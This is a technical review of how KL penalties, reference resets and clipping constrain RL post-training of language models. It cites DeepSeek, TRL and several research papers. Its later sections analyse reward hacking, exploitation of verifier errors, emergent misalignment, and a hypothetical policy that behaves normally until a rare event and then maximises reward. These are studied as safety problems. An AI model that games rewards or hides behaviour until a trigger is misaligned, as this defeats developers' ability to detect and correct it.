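It is surprising that a penalty with a weight of 0.0001 could dominate anything. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) points to a likely cause in the way GRPO estimates KL divergence. An exact calculation needs the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary, so GRPO uses only the sampled token. With $u=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi$, the ratio of the token's probabilities under the reference and the current policy, the estimate is

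$$u-\log u-1.$$

The gradient of this estimate pushes the token's log probability up with weight $\beta(u-1)$. If a token is 1,000 times as likely under the reference as under the current policy, the weight is $999\beta$. At NVIDIA's $\beta$ of 0.0001, a token with $u=10{,}000$ gets about the same weight as an advantage of 1 would give it. A few such tokens in a batch could produce large, noisy updates, which may explain some of the KL spikes that NVIDIA saw.

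DeepSeek's correction multiplies the estimate by $\pi/\pi_{\text{old}}$ before taking the gradient. The weight on fresh responses is then $\beta\log u$, which is only $6.9\beta$ when $u=1{,}000$. The correction also changes which divergence training minimises. Averaged over fresh responses, the original gradient is that of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, although the estimate measures $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The corrected gradient is that of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, the divergence in the standard RLHF objective. ProRL v2 made a similar change by penalising half the squared log-ratio, whose gradient also grows with $\log u$.

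These corrections are another way to handle a KL term that grows too strong. A reset sets every $u$ back to 1, but large values can build up again before the next reset. The corrected estimate limits their effect throughout training without moving the reference.

### DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek-V3.2 combined reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in a single GRPO stage. It kept the reference penalty but varied its strength by domain. DeepSeek found that a weak penalty, or none, could give better results in mathematics.

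V3.2 also limits policy changes on the side that R1's clipping did not restrict. It discards a below-average response if its tokens have become too improbable since the model generated it, measured by the response's average $\log(\pi_{\text{old}}/\pi)$. The old probabilities come directly from the inference software, so the test captures both changes from learning and the training-inference mismatch. This centres the limit on the behaviour policy, as Qi and colleagues recommend. Above-average responses are exempt because DeepSeek considers stale bad examples the main danger. Discarding these responses improved stability in some otherwise unstable runs.

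Two further measures keep the probability ratios meaningful: routing replay, which DeepSeek found crucial for stability, and excluding the same tokens from the vocabulary in training as in generation. Many systems sample only from the most probable tokens, which raises those tokens' probabilities. If a system discards tokens that total 10 per cent of the probability, a token at 0.45 rises to 0.50. If training then used the full vocabulary, that token's ratio would be 0.45/0.50, or 0.9, before any learning.

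*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) kept GRPO for training specialists, with settings close to those of earlier models, but replaced the final mixed stage with on-policy distillation, which merges the specialists. On the final model's own responses, training minimises

$$\sum_i w_i\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{E_i}),$$

where $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist $i$ and $w_i$ its weight. More than ten specialists act as teachers. They are anchors in the sense that the loss penalises distance from them, but no reward pulls in another direction, so they determine the destination completely. If two teachers had equal weight on the same prompt, the best policy would be their geometric mixture. For a choice between two tokens, teachers that give the first a probability of 0.9 and 0.5 would produce 0.75. In practice, DeepSeek intends the model to learn mainly from the specialist relevant to each task.

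Earlier distillation methods estimated this divergence from the sampled token alone. DeepSeek found that such estimates were noisy and often made training unstable, so V4 calculates the divergence over the whole vocabulary.

### Other limits around the old policy

Kimi k1.5's squared loss and MiniMax's CISPO are alternatives to ordinary clipping, while other recipes add a second limit to it. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) combines DAPO's clipping range with a rule, which it credits to the GLM team, that gives no gradient to a token whose ratio is too far from 1, whichever direction the update would move the ratio. With both limits, the model kept improving past 75 iterations, which it did not do with a plain importance-sampling objective.

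GSPO, from the developers of Qwen, clips the average per-token ratio over a response, so its clipping ranges look far narrower. Jia and colleagues used limits of 0.997 and 1.005 for one Qwen model. Over 1,000 tokens, these limits still let a response become about 20 times less probable or 147 times more probable. For the distilled model, which changed less during training, they lowered the upper limit to 1.0003, which lets a response of that length become at most 1.35 times as probable.

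A penalty for moving away from the policy that generated the data can also supplement clipping. In small experiments that trained models from scratch, *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) added such a penalty to GRPO with a weight of 0.04. Without it, GRPO collapsed when rewards came only at the end of a task, and errors rose during training. Dropping "the KL term" can mean removing this penalty or, as in DAPO, removing a penalty for moving away from the initial model.

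| Recipe | Limit around the old or behaviour policy | Penalty toward a reference | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeekMath* | Clipping, inactive with one update per batch | $\beta=0.04$ | Fixed, or reset each iteration in the iterative version |
| Kimi k1.5 | Squared loss on the log-ratio | Same term | Old policy, replaced each iteration |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Clipping with $\epsilon=10$ | $\beta=0.001$ | Replaced every 400 steps |
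| *DAPO* | Clipping, 0.8–1.28 | None | Dropped |
| *Scaling Up RL* | Clipping, 0.8–1.4 | $\beta=0.0001$ | Reset when scores fell or stalled |
| ProRL v2, from NVIDIA | Clipping, 0.8–1.28 | Yes | Reset every 200–500 steps |
| *Olmo 3* | Clip-Higher and capped importance weights | None | Dropped |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Clipping and a mask on stale below-average responses | Varies by domain, sometimes none | Kept where the penalty applies |
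| *Aryabhata 2* | Clipping with a raised upper limit | None | Dropped |

### Checkable and learned rewards

Developers have the strongest case for dropping the reference when a program checks the answer. A reward model is trained on a limited set of responses, often written by a policy close to the reference, and may misjudge responses unlike them. A program that compares a final answer with the correct one does not become less accurate as the policy moves away from the reference. Removing the reference also saves memory and computation.

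A checker doesn't correct faults it doesn't test for. R1-Zero solved problems well, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. Its training included a reference penalty throughout, but the penalty's weight was tiny, the first reference was a base model, and each later reference had already learned some of these habits. DeepSeek started R1's training with examples of readable reasoning and added a reward for the share of words in the target language. This reward directly targeted language mixing, though it slightly lowered performance on the tasks.

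Staying close to the reference model matters more when the reward is learned. DeepSeekMath gives over-optimisation of the reward model as the standard reason for penalising distance from the reference, and DAPO's developers accept staying near the initial model as an aim of RLHF. DeepSeek also limited training on learned rewards in R1's second reinforcement learning stage, using preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

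DeepSeek-V4 changed the reward instead. For tasks that no program can check, DeepSeek replaced reward models that output a single number with a generative one that reasons about a response against written criteria. The policy itself serves as this reward model, and DeepSeek trains it to judge and answer at the same time. DeepSeek reports that this makes scoring highly robust with few human labels. However, the judge changes along with the policy, so shared errors could be hard to detect.

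*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resetting the reference with lowering $\beta$, which is equivalent in the ideal case. The two produced similar scores from the reward model, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. This suggests that resets are less dangerous with a learned reward than the equivalence would imply. The paper attributes the difference in true reward to the path that optimisation takes. This agrees with what Gorbatovski and colleagues found for TR-DPO.

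*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* also supports resets, but with a stronger penalty than these recipes use. It analyses a version of PPO that has no clipping and resets the reference at the start of every outer round. The reference policy also generates that round's responses, so one KL penalty limits distance from both the reference and the behaviour policy. A strong penalty keeps the probability ratios moderate, which reduces gradient noise, and the algorithm comes within any chosen distance of the best performance with high probability. R1's penalty was weak, and its reference was up to 25 batches old. None of the recipes with resets in the table combines frequent resets with a strong penalty, as the theorem requires.

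### DPO stages and library defaults

Some open recipes still use DPO as an intermediate stage. Tülu 3 uses it for its preference stage, with the supervised model as a fixed reference. Its developers compute the reference's log probabilities once and store them, which saves memory but works only if the reference never changes.

Training libraries make a fixed reference the usual choice for DPO. By default, the DPO trainer in TRL, Hugging Face's library, uses the starting model as the reference and sets $\beta=0.1$. The `sync_ref_model` option, which is off by default, adds TR-DPO's moving reference. In TRL's 2025 releases, switching it on with its default settings moves the reference's weights 60 per cent of the way to the policy's every 512 steps. Both numbers come from TR-DPO's Pythia experiments, which used 60 per cent for the soft update and 512 steps for the hard update, a separate method.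 TRL's combination matches neither method, and the reference would never move in a run shorter than 512 steps.

TRL's GRPO trainer has the same option, so an engineer could reproduce R1's schedule by copying the full policy into the reference every 400 steps. The trainer's default $\beta$ was originally 0.04, the value DeepSeekMath used. During 2025 its maintainers changed the default to 0, and at that setting the trainer does not load a reference model. The verl library, which both DAPO and NVIDIA's first ProRL report used, can subtract a KL penalty from the reward or add one to the loss, but does neither by default. An engineer who accepts the defaults therefore gets a fixed reference with DPO and no reference with GRPO.

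### Developers that do not publish their settings

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish how they limit policy updates in their leading models, or whether they use a reference policy and how often they replace it. In March 2025, DAPO's developers complained that OpenAI's account of o1 and DeepSeek's R1 report withheld key details of training. The current R1 report supplies many of them, including the KL weight, the clipping limit and the 400-step schedule, but OpenAI has released no comparable account of o1. The recipes in the table therefore come from developers of open models and may not represent the most capable systems.

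## What an anchor can and cannot protect: true quality, earlier abilities and safe behaviour

Penalising divergence from a reference policy is partly a safety measure. It assumes that the reference behaves acceptably, that any policy close to it in KL divergence does too, and that training keeps the policy close. Any one of these assumptions can be false. The reference may have faults, a small divergence may allow a large change in behaviour, and limiting divergence in each round may not limit it over the whole run.

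### How far behaviour can change within a small divergence

Suppose the reference policy gives a particular harmful response to some prompt once in 1,000 attempts. A policy that always gives this response has a KL divergence from the reference of $\log 1000$, or 6.9 nats (the unit of KL divergence when logarithms are natural). Language-model training often moves a policy much further. REBEL's PPO baselines, for example, reach 27 to 29 nats. A divergence that large may come entirely from harmless changes in wording, but it is too large to rule out the harmful response.

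Much tighter limits do guarantee something. If the reference gives the response once in 1,000 attempts, the highest probability that a policy can give it is:

| Limit on KL(trained ‖ reference) for the prompt | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 3.7% |
| 1 | 22% |
| 6.9 | 100% |

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) applies the same reasoning to programs that sometimes accept wrong answers. The trained policy rarely exploits these errors if the reference seldom does and the KL limit is small. But the penalty restricts only the amount of change, not its direction, because it depends only on the two policies, whichever answers are correct.

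An exact optimum would also preserve some of the reference's good behaviour. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) points out that KL-regularised training should leave the odds between two equally rewarded responses as they were in the reference. If the reference solves a problem properly 10 per cent of the time and passes the check with a trick 0.1 per cent of the time, proper solutions should remain 100 times as common as the trick. Real models don't preserve these odds exactly because all prompts share the same parameters. In the paper's experiments, models exploited a shortcut more when it worked across more prompts, and this effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model.

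A limit around the old policy does not prevent the rare response from taking over. Let each round double its odds, which is what an exact old-policy step does when the response's reward advantage is $0.69\lambda$:

| Round | Probability of the response | KL(new ‖ old) for that round | KL(new ‖ starting policy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | – | 0 |
| 4 | 1.6% | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 6.0% | 0.011 | 0.19 |
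| 8 | 20% | 0.034 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 51% | 0.059 | 2.80 |
| 20 | 99.9% | 0.0003 | 6.89 |

No round moves the policy by more than 0.06 nats, and the first ten moves add up to 0.19 nats. Yet after ten rounds the policy is 2.8 nats from where it began and gives the harmful response about half the time.

### Over-optimisation of a reward model

Training could favour a harmful response if the reward model scored it too highly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues measured how such errors affect true quality. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the large model. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the large model's score, which they called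 the gold score.

The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The peak is at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. If $a$ were three times $b$, for example, quality would peak at 55 nats and return to its starting level at about 400.

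No single divergence is safe for every run, because the divergence at which the gold score peaks depends on the reward model and the optimisation method. Larger proxies and more preference data gave higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for a 6-billion-parameter policy as for a 1.2-billion-parameter one. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Even at $n = 1{,}000$, best-of-$n$ sampling has a divergence of only 5.9 nats.

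Adding a KL penalty toward the starting model raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score, so its effect resembled stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. They set the penalty to zero in their other reinforcement learning experiments, so PPO's limit around the old policy was the only anchor in most of the runs that over-optimised. That limit slows movement away from the starting model, and it appeared to produce less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty. The researchers could not explain why and did not run an experiment to isolate the effect.

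Later work supports the general pattern. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) added the amount of preference data to the scaling law. With a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies based on models of 0.6 to 4 billion, the fit had an $R^2$ of 97 to 99 per cent. Rafailov and colleagues found that direct methods also over-optimise, and TR-DPO's quality peaked further from the supervised model than DPO's did. The distance at which quality starts to fall therefore also depends on the route training takes.

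It is therefore reasonable to look for warning signs other than distance. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reward hacking often exploits sharp peaks in the reward, where a small change in the policy changes the score a lot. In a run with a language model as the judge, the gradient grew just as true reward collapsed. Penalising large gradients worked well enough to replace the KL penalty entirely, both with that judge and with a reward model.

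### Carrying the policy forward or starting again

Retraining the reward model on the policy's latest responses can correct its errors, but the policy may already have learned to exploit them. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) compared ways to start each new round of training. They trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy for four rounds. In each round, the latest policy generated new responses to 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled them in place of human judges. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds.

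They compared three starting points:

- The supervised model, which discards all earlier policy training but keeps what the reward model has learned.
- The latest policy, which keeps all earlier training.
- A weighted average of the latest policy and the model from which its round began.

Returning to the supervised model was the most robust choice, especially when the reward model trained on preferences from every round. In the first round, true reward became negative beyond a divergence of about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive at large divergences, although some over-optimisation remained and gains were small after the third round.

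When the latest policy was carried forward, it over-optimised again in the second round and did not recover. Its average true reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth round. A version that used the preference data in the same way but restarted from the supervised model improved every round, so better rewards alone were not enough to repair the policy. One reason is that the policy had lost much of its entropy, so it had few alternative responses to learn from. Averaging generally improved results steadily, but the runs that had over-optimised most severely still did not recover.

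The KL penalty can't explain the advantage of restarting, because its weight was only 0.0001 and policies still moved hundreds of nats. Restarting helped by removing the movement accumulated in earlier rounds, but it also means the policy must relearn whatever was useful in the previous round. With a larger reward model, averaging came closer to matching restarting, so carrying some progress forward may be less risky when the reward is more accurate.

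### Forgetting earlier abilities

A policy may also lose abilities that the new reward does not measure. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested each on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge and programming. They also trained a robot-control model. At the same level of skill on the new task, models trained with reinforcement learning lost much less of their earlier ability than those trained with supervised fine-tuning, although the reinforcement learning objective had no reference penalty.

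The best predictor of forgetting was $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, the divergence between the starting model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$, averaged over prompts from the new task. A quadratic curve in this divergence explained 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting in the language-model experiments. Shenfeld and colleagues also trained a small network to classify digits as odd or even, and measured how much it forgot about recognising clothes. In this toy problem, the same divergence explained 96 per cent of the variation, the reverse divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$ explained 93 per cent, and total variation distance explained 80 per cent. No measure of change in the network's weights or internal activations explained more than 58 per cent.

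Their explanation is that a policy trained on its own samples tends to find a nearby solution. If a model answers correctly 20 per cent of the time, the closest policy that is always correct keeps the correct answers in their existing proportions and is $\log 5$, or 1.6 nats, away. A supervised dataset might instead teach one particular correct answer that the model gives once in 1,000 attempts, and a policy that always gives that answer is 6.9 nats away.

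Two tests support this account. In the toy problem, supervised training on the correct labels closest to the starting model caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. On the science questions, a method that trained only on the current policy's correct samples behaved like GRPO, while an offline method that also learned from incorrect answers behaved like supervised fine-tuning. The protection therefore came from training on the policy's own responses, not from a reference penalty.

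Other experiments have found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but divergence accounted for only about 27 per cent of the variation in lost performance (a correlation of 0.52). Its divergence estimates used only 100 examples, so noise may partly explain the weaker link. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) argues that divergence in outputs does not fully predict forgetting. In its tests on a small Qwen model, reinforcement learning preserved more of the internal circuits that supported earlier abilities, but learned the new task more slowly.

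Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, challenged the idea that reinforcement learning is naturally resistant to forgetting. They trained vision-language models on five recent tasks in sequence, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, average accuracy across the tasks was:

| Method | Just after training on each task | After the whole sequence |
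|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| CPO, their method | 69.7% | 67.3% |

Reinforcement learning still forgot less than supervised fine-tuning, but it lost 11 points with GRPO and 14 with GSPO. Luo and colleagues report no consistent benefit from the KL penalty across three model sizes, but on this model the penalty raised final accuracy by 3.7 points and reduced initial learning by only 0.7.

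They attribute the penalty's weakness to the prompts on which training computes it. Let $\bar D$ be the average KL divergence per token from the old policy to the new one on prompts from an earlier task. If responses have at most $H$ tokens and rewards span a range $B$, performance on the earlier task can fall by at most

$$B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D}.$$

For 1,000 tokens, a range of 1 and a divergence of 0.0001 per token, the maximum loss is 0.22. The usual penalty measures divergence on the new task's prompts instead, so it gives no such guarantee for old tasks unless the two sets of prompts are similar. CPO avoids storing old prompts by penalising changes to the parameters that moved most during earlier tasks. When Luo and colleagues protected the same number of randomly chosen parameters, final accuracy was only 56.2 per cent.

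*Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that removing the KL penalty makes little difference to forgetting. Forgetting was slightly lower with the penalty in all four comparisons, but each difference was smaller than the variation between runs. In theory, a penalty can help more if its target includes the old behaviour. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that training toward such a target, with the trained policy as the first argument of the KL divergence, preserves the old behaviour almost entirely when old and new responses are well separated. Supervised training on new data alone does not preserve it.

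Safety training can fade like other abilities. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) trained models for safety with GRPO and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems. Both safety and helpfulness scores fell as the models moved away from their safety-trained versions. Most runs stayed within 0.3 nats per token, which adds up to as much as 30 nats over a 100-token response.

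### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. For instance, a model that learns to write insecure code may start suggesting self-harm in response to everyday questions. A penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model clearly protects against this effect.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. They added a KL penalty toward the original model, computed on the same training examples. An alternative defence mixed in 5 per cent of ordinary safe examples, chosen because misaligned models found them much less likely than the aligned model did. The table gives the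 percentage of the 7-billion-parameter model's responses that an automatic judge classed as misaligned, on general questions ("broad") and on the subject of the training data ("narrow"):

| Training data | Broad, no defence | Broad, KL penalty | Broad, safe examples | Narrow, no defence | Narrow, KL penalty | Narrow, safe examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 51.6 | 25.7 | 52.8 |
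| Legal | 25.3 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 22.7 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 51.7 | 35.8 | 52.4 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 16.8 | 6.6 | 18.2 |

The KL penalty reduced broad misalignment by 90 to 92 per cent and the narrow behaviour by 31 to 62 per cent. Kaczér and colleagues used the narrow behaviour to test whether a defence lets a model learn what its training data teach, so the second reduction is a drawback even when the behaviour is bad advice. A company that sells fine-tuning would not want the penalty to interfere in the same way with a customer's legitimate task.

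In tests on harmless tasks, the KL penalty reduced accuracy most when the correct behaviour contradicted what the reference model had already learned. One task was to simplify arithmetic expressions in which the operation symbols had swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30 to 38 per cent accuracy on the three altered versions, but with the penalty accuracy stayed at 0 or 1 per cent. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, the penalty lowered accuracy from 90.7 to 87.7 per cent. On questions in Faroese, a language the model knew poorly, it raised accuracy from 41.6 to 44.6 per cent.

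Most of these scores come from single runs, and the penalty's effect depends on its weight. The reference also protects the model only while the penalty is active. Kaczér and colleagues cite work in which broad misalignment returned after a little further training without the penalty.

### Reward errors with heavy tails

The protection can also fail while the penalty is active if the reward occasionally contains enormous errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied rewards of the form $U=V+X$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of values above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. They proved that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies earn arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

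Suppose the reference policy produces a reward error above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, so an error above 10,000 occurs once in 100 million responses. A new policy could produce such errors once in 1,000 responses and otherwise copy the reference. Its average reward would rise by at least about 10, but its KL divergence from the reference would be only about 0.01. Using larger, rarer errors would give the same gain with even less divergence. If true quality has light tails, the new policy's average quality stays close to the reference's, so nearly all the apparent improvement comes from error.

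Light-tailed errors are much less dangerous, provided they are independent of true quality. The KL-regularised optimum multiplies each response's probability by $e^{V/\beta}e^{X/\beta}$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is the error. When $V$ and $X$ are independent, the second factor does not change the distribution of $V$, so lowering $\beta$ keeps improving true quality. Kwa and colleagues proved that true quality can grow without limit in this case if it has no upper bound.

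Their tests suggest that current reward models have light-tailed scores. They used a small Pythia-based reward model to score 30,000 random token sequences, and the 7-billion-parameter Starling reward model to score 16,000 responses from a Llama model. Both sets of scores looked roughly normal, though Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous. They also searched for sequences that Starling scored unusually highly. Producing the highest-scoring sequence 1 per cent of the time would have required 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

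Over-optimisation therefore probably has a different cause. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors depend on quality, because the features that earn undeserved reward also make responses worse. They also acknowledge that the disastrous policies in their theorem are not the only high-reward ones, so training might not find them. A bounded reward, such as a pass-or-fail check, removes the heavy tail but not the rare-response problem, which requires only that some wrong answer passes.

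### When the reference imitates trusted people

The reference model only approximates the people whose behaviour developers want to preserve. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can be close to an imitator without being close to the people it imitates. Suppose those people never take a certain harmful action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 0.005 because it has not seen enough evidence to rule it out. The people's KL divergence from the imitator is only 0.005, and a trained policy identical to the imitator has a divergence of zero from it, but the policy's divergence from the people is infinite.

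Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which averages over every computable hypothesis about how the people behave and gives simpler hypotheses more weight. One hypothesis is that they behave normally until some unprecedented event, then act to maximise the reward. Until the event occurs, this hypothesis makes the same predictions as the hypothesis that they always behave normally, so the data cannot change the two hypotheses' relative weights. If the first takes 20 more bits to describe, its weight stays at about one millionth of the other's. A policy can then wait for the event and maximise the reward afterwards, with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 14 nats.

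More training data helps very little, because new situations that are simple to describe keep arising. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The theorem assumes that the policy can find a near-optimal plan and that near-maximal reward is dangerous. It also assumes an imitator that nobody could build, which they call the main limitation of the negative result.

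They looked for a milder version of the effect in the language model Mixtral. The policy played a teacher in a conversation and earned a reward when the student's replies sounded positive, while the original Mixtral played the student. A hard limit kept the policy within 10 or 20 nats of Mixtral over each 256-token conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student replied with silence too, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few empty replies, and continued silence added very little. GPT-3.5 judged the original Mixtral the better teacher in 89 per cent of comparisons with the 20-nat policies and 85 per cent with the 10-nat ones.

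The experiment shows that a policy can use a small KL budget to switch to a simple pattern and then continue it with little further divergence. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend tracking total divergence instead of divergence per token. In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, average divergence per token was lower, but empty replies were at least as frequent. The experiment did not test planning or deliberate waiting, and both models were too weak to confirm the full theorem.

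The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which combines several plausible models of the trusted people by giving each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the true model is among them, a KL limit around the pessimistic imitator is at least as strict as one around the people themselves, and an action they would never take stays impossible. These lowest probabilities may sum to less than 1, and the policy requests help with the remaining probability. There is no practical way yet to build such an imitator for a large language model.

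Replacing KL divergence with total variation would make the problem worse. A total variation limit of 0.01 lets a policy take an action 1 per cent of the time even if the reference never takes it, whereas any finite KL limit rules that out. Cohen and colleagues proved that under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the flawed reward. Total variation can therefore be a poor measure for ruling out dangerous behaviour, even if it is a sensible one for controlling the error of a single update, as in DPPO.

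### What each anchor contributes

A fixed reference limits how often the optimal policy gives a response that the reference gives once in 1,000 times. If the reward model scores that response 1 point higher than every other, the optimal policy gives it 0.3 per cent of the time at $\beta=1$, 13 per cent at $\beta=0.2$ and 96 per cent at $\beta=0.1$. Some recent recipes set $\beta$ to 0.001 or less, which effectively removes the limit. Moving the reference to the latest policy also raises the limit.

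An old-policy limit does not cap how far the policy can drift over many rounds, but it prevents some sudden failures and gives developers time to notice gradual ones. In the doubling example, the harmful response reaches 1.6 per cent after four rounds. An evaluator who samples 100 responses to that prompt has an 80 per cent chance of seeing it, while the policy is still 0.03 nats from its starting point. Developers could then correct the reward and return to an earlier version of the model. This works only if they test the right prompt and recognise the response as harmful, because the limit applies equally to harmful changes and improvements.
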